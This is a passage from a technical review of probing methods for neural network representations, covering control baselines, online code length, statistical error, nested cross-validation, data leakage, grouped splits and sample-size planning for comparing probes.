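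Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given many labels, the classifier could identify neighbouring words from the untrained network's activations and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from an activation. These were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one, which supports their explanation. A small training set can therefore make a control more informative, because memorising word combinations takes far more examples than reading off a property the network has already computed.

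Linear probes can also do well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang tested a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's first and second layers. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the two trained layers.

### Why random features support linear probes

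Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use the theory of random features to explain why untrained networks do so well. Suppose each coordinate of the activation is a random function $\psi_j(t)$ of the input $t$, drawn independently of the others and never larger than $K$ in size. Suppose also that a weighted average over all the functions that could be drawn, with weights $\beta$, equals the property $g(t)$ exactly. A network of width $d$ contains only $d$ of these functions, but a linear probe can average those:

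$$\hat g(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j\,\psi_j(t).$$

This is an average of $d$ independent terms, each with mean $g(t)$, so its expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{K^2R^2}{d},$$

where $R^2$ is the mean of $\beta^2$ over all possible functions. More complicated properties need larger weights and so have a larger $R$. With $K = 1$ and $R = 5$, a width of 2,500 brings the expected squared error down to 0.01 or less, without any training of the network.

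The argument shows only that a good linear rule exists. Finding that rule may take many labels, which would fit the untrained network's collapse in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. The argument also doesn't show how wide a real network must be, so Kutluozen and colleagues measured this on DINOv3, an image model with a width of 768. They generated cartoon scenes in two drawing styles and trained ridge probes on 5,000 images per style to predict 12 coordinates giving the positions of people and animals.

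With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the probes explained 91% of the variance in the positions when the network was trained and 66% when it was not. A fixed penalty would have exaggerated this difference, because it lowered the trained network's score only to 88% but the untrained network's to 33%. The untrained activations had much less total variance, so the same penalty shrank their useful signal far more. The penalty therefore needs to be tuned separately for an untrained baseline.

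Even a fair comparison with an untrained network can be misleading, because the property may already be easy to decode from the input. Positions in these scenes were easier to decode from the trained network than from the untrained one. But a linear probe on the raw pixels of the images, shrunk to 32 by 32, explained 99.5% of the variance in position, more than the probe on the trained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues also counted how many principal components it takes to capture 90% of the activation variance that the positions can predict. In one of the drawing styles, the trained network needed 17 components, while five untrained versions needed 55 to 59. Training had moved the positions towards the directions of greatest variance, which are the ones PCA keeps.

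For a single yes/no property, the corresponding share is $\rho$, the part of the signal that PCA keeps. But the 90% figure covers all 12 coordinates together, so some of them may lie mostly outside the top 17 components. A ridge or logistic probe may also rely on low-variance components that contribute little to this share. The positions predicted less than a fifth of the trained network's total variance, so most of the variation that PCA ranks is unrelated to them. These results come from an image model and need repeating on language models.

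An untrained network is also an imperfect baseline, because its random weights preserve information that training can destroy. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) classified photographs into ten categories by comparing each image's activation with its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 40.6% with an untrained network and 12.4% with one trained to memorise random labels. It rose to 76.2% when training on random labels also included randomly cropped, recoloured and blended versions of the images, so training can also produce useful features without any correct labels. Higher accuracy with a trained network than with an untrained one shows that training made the property easier to decode, but not that the network uses it.

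### Online code length

Zhang and Bowman's comparison depended heavily on the number of labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that combines results from several training sizes.

Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one of them has the labels, and she sends them to the other in blocks. Neither has a trained probe at first, so the first block costs $\log_2 c$ bits per label, where $c$ is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap to correct. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. If the blocks end at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

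$$L = t_1\log_2 c \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Take 80 yes/no labels and two invented networks. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

| Labels sent | Training labels | Network A: probability | Bits | Network B: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
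| 1–10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

With 40 training labels, the two probes perform equally well, but network B's code is almost twice as long because its probe learned more slowly. Code length is approximately the area under a curve of prediction loss against the number of training labels.

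Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173. They separately compared ELMo's first layer with a randomly initialised version on part-of-speech tagging. Accuracy was 97.8% with the trained layer and 95.7% with the random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

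They report that code length was more stable than accuracy. Code length ranked the real tags on the word vectors ahead of the random ones in all ten probe designs, while accuracy did so in only two. Changing the random seed also changed the order of ELMo's layers by accuracy, but not by code length. However, the ten designs varied only the number and size of the hidden layers, and the training set had 950,028 words. This is weak evidence that code length would be stable for someone with 200 labels, whose result can depend on several choices.

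The order of the data matters most at the start. If the file is sorted by class, the first ten labels may all be positive, and the probe may then give every new example a 99% chance of being positive. Each wrong prediction at that confidence adds 6.6 bits to the code length. If half of the next ten labels are negative, network A's second block takes 33 bits instead of 3.2. Random shuffling makes this extreme case unlikely, but averaging over several orders is still sensible when there are few labels.

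The penalty matters because an unpenalised logistic probe becomes overconfident on separable data, and confident errors add heavily to the code length. Each penalty should be chosen using only the labels already sent, since the receiver has no others.

The block sizes also matter. Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, which would be a fifth of a label in a set of 200. Zhu and colleagues derive a bound on how far a probe's measured result can be from that of the best possible probe. For online code length, the bound is proportional to $n/t_1$, so a smaller first block makes it looser. The bound for the difference in accuracy between a real task and its control is twice the bound for a single accuracy. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller.

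A code length also needs a suitable baseline. If only 5% of the 80 labels were positive, someone who knew that rate could encode them in about 23 bits without looking at the activations, so network A's 19.2 bits would be a small improvement. Comparisons with random labels or an untrained network should use the same data order, blocks and tuning procedure. A much shorter code for the real labels on the trained network would then show that the probe needs fewer examples to predict them than it needs in the controls. It would not show which cue the probe uses, because a probe that detects statement length could learn just as fast.

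## Studies of measurement error: test size, data leakage and comparisons between probes

Every score in the previous sections, including the control scores, is an estimate from a finite number of held-out examples. With few labels, the error of that estimate is often larger than the effect a researcher wants to detect.

### The error of one accuracy

Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of $p$ and a researcher tests it on $N_{\text{test}}$ independent examples. The 95% margin of error is about

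$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N_{\text{test}}}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±11 percentage points with 50 test examples, ±5.5 with 200 and ±2.5 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. AUROC is no easier to measure precisely. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of about ±0.12 with 25 positives and 25 negatives, and ±0.03 with 500 of each.

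The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If a probe gets all 50 test examples right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a probe with a true accuracy of 94% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, avoids this problem. For 40 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%.

*Sample Size Analysis for Machine Learning Clinical Validation Studies* recommends choosing a test size that gives a narrow confidence interval, because validation is meant to measure how well a model performs. For a probe that is right about 80% of the time, a margin of ±5 points takes about 250 test examples. People often choose a test size by asking instead how many examples they need to show that a probe beats chance.

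### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

To measure the share of positives a monitor catches at a 1% false-positive rate, a researcher must first find the threshold that 1% of negatives exceed. With 100 held-out negatives, a single example determines that threshold.

The table shows how much this matters, calculated for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 whose scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes. The probe's true recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 50%. The researcher sets the threshold so that exactly 1% of the held-out negatives reach it. The ranges cover 95% of samples.

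| Held-out negatives | True false-positive rate at that threshold | True recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 3.6% | 12% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 40% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 47% to 53% |

Having few positives adds a separate error. With 50 held-out positives and a recall near 50%, the margin is ±14 points even if the threshold is exactly right. A hundred negatives are enough to calculate this measure, but calculating it with any precision takes thousands. Negatives are usually easy to obtain, and testing the probe is a good use for them.

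### Picking the best of 32 layers

If none of a model's 32 layers encodes the property, each probe has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score on 50 test examples has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The highest of the 32 scores will on average be 2.07 standard deviations above the mean if the scores are independent and normally distributed. The best layer will therefore score about 65% by chance.

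Scores from different layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$:

| Test examples | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.6% | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| 200 | 57.3% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 53.3% | 52.3% | 51.0% |

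Correlation between layers' scores reduces the bias from picking the best layer, but it also makes the scores rise or fall together by chance. With 50 test examples and $r = 0.9$, about one test set in six raises the average score across layers to 57% or more, and the best layer then typically scores at least 61%. These scores would form a fairly smooth curve when plotted against depth, so smoothness is poor evidence that a curve reflects the network rather than the test set.

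The same bias that affected the choice of $m$ in the Pythia experiments also affects the choice of penalty and token position. Testing only the chosen settings on held-out data removes it.

### Nested validation

With 200 labels, setting aside separate validation and test sets leaves each of them small. Nested cross-validation uses every label for testing once without letting any test label influence the probe that it tests:

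1. Divide the 200 examples into five outer folds of 40.
2. Put one outer fold aside. Divide the other 160 examples into five inner folds.
3. For each combination of layer, $m$ and penalty, train on four inner folds and score on the fifth, rotating through all five. Pick the combination with the best average.
4. Retrain with that combination on all 160 examples and score the result on the 40 examples set aside.
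5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold and average the five scores.

With 32 layers and six penalties, this means training 4,805 probes, all on the same stored activations. The researcher then runs the selection procedure once more on all 200 examples to get the probe they will use.

The average score measures the whole procedure, including selection, rather than any one probe. Selection may yield a different layer in each of the five outer folds. If so, the researcher can report how well probing works on this network but has little basis for saying which layer encodes the property best. The estimate also tends to be slightly low, because the probe in each outer fold trains on 160 examples and the final probe trains on 200.

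Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested validation methods on pure noise. They generated 50 Gaussian noise features for two classes, selected a subset of the features, tuned a classifier and estimated its accuracy, with sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. Nested cross-validation gave about 50%, the chance level, at every sample size, as did splitting the data into training and test sets before selecting features.

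They also tried a shortcut in which feature selection and tuning used the whole dataset, and cross-validation only refitted the finished model. Its estimates were well above 50% in small samples and still visibly too high at 1,000. (They call this version "K-fold" cross-validation, but ordinary K-fold cross-validation with all the selection inside each fold does not have this bias.)

Two intermediate versions of the experiment showed where the bias came from. In the first, only feature selection used the whole dataset, and the estimates were significantly above chance at every sample size. In the second, only tuning used the whole dataset, and the estimates were significantly above chance at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine with a flexible nonlinear boundary, but at 2% for logistic regression. The logistic regression result is mildly reassuring for someone who tunes only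 the penalty of a linear probe, but the experiment did not include anything like a choice among 32 layers, where each option supplies a new set of features.

### What brain decoding and medical prediction show

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain recordings with many measurements and few examples, and they met these problems before people who probe language models did. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) collected sample sizes from 642 neuroimaging studies and found a median of 89.

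He simulated two Gaussian classes that a linear classifier could separate with 75% accuracy, then compared the classifier's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. With 100 examples, 90% of the estimates were within about 10 percentage points of the accuracy on new data, similar to the errors he and his colleagues had found on real brain images. A binomial calculation for 100 examples gives a 90% range of only ±7 points, but it leaves out the variation that comes from training the classifier and any dependence between examples.

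Many researchers instead calculate an error bar from the spread of scores across folds. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. An unlucky sample can therefore push all five scores in the same direction, and the spread between them doesn't reveal it. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a study of drug-activity prediction, adapted the simulation to AUROC and also found the error bars too narrow.

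Leaving out one example at a time does not fix this. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a review of cross-validation in neuroimaging, found that leave-one-out gives unstable and biased estimates. Varoquaux recommends repeatedly holding out a random 20% of the data, which gave slightly smaller errors in his simulations. He stresses that repeated holdout can't make up for a small sample.

Varoquaux also used real data to measure how analytical choices affect accuracy. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other scanning session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then tested almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and image smoothing. With all 12 sessions, accuracy ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Someone free to choose among these combinations could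 have reported a substantial effect where none existed, even though the combinations were closely related, as the layers of a network are.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, applied three kinds of classifier to random noise and found accuracies of 70% or more in small samples. They offer a table of scores that a classifier has to exceed before its result is statistically significant. For two balanced classes:

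| Examples | $p < 0.05$ | $p < 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 85% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 58% | 65% |
| 200 | 56% | 61% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57% |

A score must exceed the threshold, not just equal it. With 20 examples, 14 correct answers is exactly 70%, but random guessing would get at least 14 right 5.8% of the time.

The thresholds come from the binomial distribution, which assumes independent predictions. Cross-validated predictions are not quite independent, because the folds share training data. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, which uses the same method, gives 100 examples as the minimum needed to match the results of a permutation test. With fewer examples, a permutation test that repeats the whole procedure is safer.

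The thresholds are also valid only if the researcher tried a single classifier. For 50 examples the 5% threshold is 62%, but the best of 32 independent probes that guess at random scores higher than that on average. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of the 32 exceeds the threshold.

Published results show the pattern these errors would produce. Vabalas and colleagues surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Reported accuracy fell as samples grew, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and log sample size. Varoquaux found a similar decline across several reviews of neuroimaging. Larger studies should, if anything, report higher accuracy, since their classifiers have more training data.

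The decline could also have causes other than faulty validation. Journals are more likely to publish a small study when its result is impressive, which would produce the same decline even if every study had used nested validation. Varoquaux points out that larger studies may also include more varied patients, who are harder to classify. The surveys cannot separate these causes, but the noise simulations show that faulty validation alone could produce much of the decline.

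### Leakage with labels and without

Leakage occurs when information from the test examples influences how a researcher builds the probe. The most damaging kind uses the test labels. For example, suppose a researcher has 100 examples with random labels and 4,096 dimensions of independent noise. The researcher keeps the ten dimensions that correlate best with the labels over all 100 examples, then cross-validates a class-mean probe on those ten.

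With so many dimensions to choose from, the best ten correlate with the labels at about 0.33 by chance. The selection used the test examples too, so the same correlations hold in every test fold. By a rough calculation, the probe will score about 80%. If the researcher repeats the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training data, the expected score returns to 50%.

Because PCA ignores labels, many people fit it on the whole dataset before splitting. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, note that even a leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, says it is safe to screen features without labels before the split. They reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation for prediction and found that in seven, the whole dataset was preprocessed before cross-validation, in one case with PCA.

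The paper shows that including the test examples when choosing features can bias the error estimate, because those examples then no longer resemble new ones. Its main simulation kept the eight features with the highest variance, out of 100 or 1,000, and then fitted a linear regression. Computing the variances on all the data made the measured error too high, because it favoured features in which the test examples happened to have extreme values, and extreme inputs lead to larger errors. In some of the simulations, a rule that always predicted zero had a lower measured error than the regression, although the regression was better on new data.

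The bias can also go the other way. Grouping rare categories before the split made the error look too low or too high, depending on the noise and the size of the validation set. In the paper's examples, the bias disappeared as the sample grew and the number of features stayed fixed. But in a simplified version of the variance example, the bias grew in proportion to the number of features when the sample size was fixed. This is a concern for probing, where dimensions often outnumber examples.

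*A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation* (Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, 2015) tested PCA, which Moscovich and Rosset did not, on 20 biomedical datasets with 30 to 121 examples and usually thousands of variables. It compared the cross-validated error from fitting PCA to the whole dataset with the error from refitting it on each training set. In several settings, fitting PCA to the whole dataset made the error look 10% to 40% smaller than it should have, which the paper classes as a medium to strong underestimate. A true error of 20% would then appear as 12% to 18%. Normalising the data before the split made no noteworthy difference.

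The direction of the bias depends on what follows PCA. Wadia and colleagues showed that whitening training and test examples together can lower a probe's score to chance. The size of the bias in language-model activations is unknown, but it is easy to avoid. A researcher learns the means, scales and components from only the training examples, trains the probe, and applies the same transformation to the test examples, repeating this for every fold. The researcher can also fit PCA on separate unlabelled text, as long as it doesn't include the test examples.

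### Paired statements and probes that score below chance

Marks and Tegmark's datasets include about 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and about as many negated ones. In one experiment, a researcher trained logistic probes without a special penalty on 80% of each set, using activations of width 5,120 from LLaMA-2-13B, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Some probes scored well below 50%, which is about what a probe that has learned nothing should score. With some 600 test statements, chance alone would rarely take such a probe below 46%.

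This probably happened because the random split made the test labels depend on the training labels. Suppose the data contain ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the split puts all five true statements and three false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will get both wrong. Whenever a topic has equal numbers of true and false statements, an excess of one label in the training set leaves an excess of the other in the test set.

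In an extreme hypothetical case, each city appears in exactly two statements with opposite labels, and a probe memorises one label per city. With an 80/20 split, the partner of a test statement is in the training set 80% of the time, and the probe is then always wrong. For the other 20% it guesses and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 10%. With about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, the probes on city statements could fit any labels, so fitting the training set did not require them to ignore the city.

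The researcher then ran similar probes on 10,000 generated inputs, with words such as "true" and "false" or "banana" and "shed" placed at random. None of these probes scored far below 50%. This result is consistent with the explanation, but the new dataset was both larger and free of balanced topics, so either change could have removed the low scores.

Below-chance scores can arise even without topics. Suppose a dataset has ten positives and ten negatives, and a rule always predicts the more common class in its training data. When one positive is left out, the training set has nine positives and ten negatives, so the rule wrongly predicts negative. When one negative is left out, the rule wrongly predicts positive, so the leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) report in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* that below-chance rates occur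 in neuroscience data when samples are small and effects are weak.

A reliable score far below 50% usually indicates a problem with the split, so it would be a mistake to assume the property is encoded in reverse and flip the predictions.

One proposed fix is to draw the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from the full dataset. This removes the dependence between the labels, but the same statement can then appear in both sets. If a researcher draws 500 training statements from 1,500, about 28% of the test statements will also be in the training set. A probe that fits its training labels perfectly will get those statements right even when the labels are random, so it would score about 64% instead of 50%.

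A grouped split is safer because it keeps all statements about a city in the same set, either training or test, so memorising the city's label does not affect the test score.

### Tokens, templates and the number of independent examples

If related examples share a label, splitting them at random between the training and test sets overstates a probe's accuracy. Suppose a researcher labels 50 conversations as deceptive or honest and takes 20 tokens from each. A random split of the 1,000 tokens puts tokens from nearly every conversation in both sets, so the probe can succeed by recognising the conversation. Keeping all the tokens from a conversation in the same set prevents this.

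Grouping removes the bias, but the tokens in a test conversation still tend to be right or wrong together. If each group has $k$ items and the correlation between their results is $r$, then the number of independent examples is about

$$\frac{N_{\text{test}}}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, 1,000 test tokens from 50 conversations are equivalent to about 150 independent examples. The margin around an accuracy of 80% is then ±6.4 points instead of ±2.5. If the tokens of a conversation are always right or wrong together, the 1,000 tokens are equivalent to only 50 examples and the margin is ±11 points. A researcher who doesn't know $r$ can estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test data many times and recalculating the accuracy each time. The bootstrap has to resample whole conversations to account for the dependence between their tokens.

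Which group to hold out depends on the claim. To show that a truth probe works for new cities, researchers have to test it on cities that are absent from the training set. To show that it works for new wording, they have to hold out entire templates, such as every sentence of the form "The city of X is in Y". A dataset with 1,500 cities and one template can give quite a precise estimate of accuracy on new cities, but it provides no evidence about new wording.

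### McNemar's test and the power to compare two probes

When two probes face the same test examples, only the examples on which exactly one of them is right can show a difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the first probe classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the second does. McNemar's test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84.

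Suppose the first probe is two percentage points more accurate on 1,000 examples. Let $b$ be the number of examples that only the first probe gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. If $b = 50$ and $c = 30$, then $\chi^2 = 5$ and the difference is significant. If $b = 210$ and $c = 190$, the gap is the same but $\chi^2 = 1$, because a gap of 20 examples can easily arise by chance when the probes disagree on 400.

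The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true gap in accuracy is $g$ and exactly one probe is right on a share $q$ of examples, 80% power takes roughly

$$N_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{7.84\,q}{g^2}.$$

Detecting a gap of five points takes about 250 test examples when $q$ is 8% and about 630 when it is 20%. A gap of two points takes nearly 1,600 when $q$ is 8%, as in the first section's invented case, and about 3,920 when it is 20%. The invented case would need about 2,550 examples for each probe if the two were tested on separate sets instead of the same one.

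McNemar's test compares two fitted probes, not the methods that produced them. If a ridge probe beats a PCA probe when both are trained on the same 100 labelled examples, a significant result shows only that this ridge probe is better than this PCA probe. Training on a different 100 examples might reverse the order. To compare the methods, a researcher also has to repeat the training on several samples, preferably ones that don't overlap.

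### How many examples Zhu and colleagues recommend

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to plan such comparisons. A researcher runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and records the gap $g$ in accuracy. If each probe's accuracy is within $g/2$ of the best its type could achieve, the comparison can't rank them in the wrong order. A theorem from learning theory gives the number of training examples that ensures they are this close. The validation and test sets each get a quarter as many.

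The theorem applies to a finite set of $F$ possible classifiers. To keep a probe within $\varepsilon$ of the best of them with probability $1-\delta$, it requires

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2F/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

They set $\delta = 10^{-8}$ and $\varepsilon = g/2$. They then checked the recommended sizes by drawing many test sets from a large collection of labelled sentences and counting how often McNemar's test was significant. The pilot gaps and recommendations varied with the size of the pilot:

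| Comparison | Pilot gap | Recommended training examples | Training and test examples that gave 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a deliberately damaged copy, swapped words | 0.088–0.149 | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 and 256 |
| BERT and GloVe, verb tense | 0.009–0.049 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 and 4,096 |
| Logistic and nonlinear probe, sentence length | 0.025–0.049 | 40,001–148,437 | 12,288 and 3,072 |
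| Logistic and nonlinear probe, swapped words | 0.007–0.022 | 801,472–7,757,460 | More than 65,536 and 16,384 |

In the first three comparisons, the recommended sizes were more than enough, often by a factor of ten or more. In the fourth, the two probes were nearly equal, and Zhu and colleagues treat the comparison as meaningless. They suggest repeating the pilot on different subsets to recognise such cases. A single pilot is risky because the required size depends on $1/g^2$. For verb tense, one unusually small gap raised the recommendation to 4.6 million.

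The recommendations also rest on a counting error. A logistic probe on activations of width $D$ has $D+1$ weights, and each 32-bit weight can take $2^{32}$ values. The weights vary independently, so there are $2^{32(D+1)}$ possible classifiers, but the preprint gives the number as $2^{32} \times (D+1)$.

At a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.05, the preprint's count gives about 40,000 training examples, but the correct count gives about 73 million. The preprint also states that 65,536 examples keep a probe's accuracy within 0.039 of the best. With the correct count, the theorem only limits the difference to 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. For BERT's width of 768, the correction multiplies the recommendations for logistic probes by about 356. The damaged copy of BERT would then require at least six million training examples, although 1,024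 were enough in practice.

The corrected theorem is valid but far too pessimistic to use for planning, because it has to hold for any distribution of activations and labels, including ones much less favourable than those of real networks.

The power results still hold, because they come from repeated tests on real data and do not depend on the theorem. The results of a separate experiment, which compared probes on GloVe vectors with and without added random noise, also hold. With a noise variance of 0.1, 1,024 test examples were enough to tell the two apart, but with a variance of 0.03 it took up to 16,384. The advice to run a pilot first is also sound.

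The recommended sizes worked in those tests simply because they were much larger than McNemar's test needs. At a width of 768, the preprint's formula gives about $384/g^2$ training examples and therefore $96/g^2$ test examples. McNemar's test needs about $7.84\,q/g^2$. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the recommended test set is at least 12 times as large as necessary, whatever the size of the gap, if the pilot gap is accurate.

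A researcher can therefore skip the theorem and use the pilot to estimate $q$ and $g$ directly. For BERT and GloVe, most of the pilot gaps were around $g = 0.035$. If exactly one probe is right on 20% of sentences ($q = 0.2$), the formula gives about 1,300 test examples, which fits the finding that 1,024 were too few and 4,096 were enough. But a pilot of 64 examples can't measure a gap that small, because its margin of error would be about ±0.11. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice.
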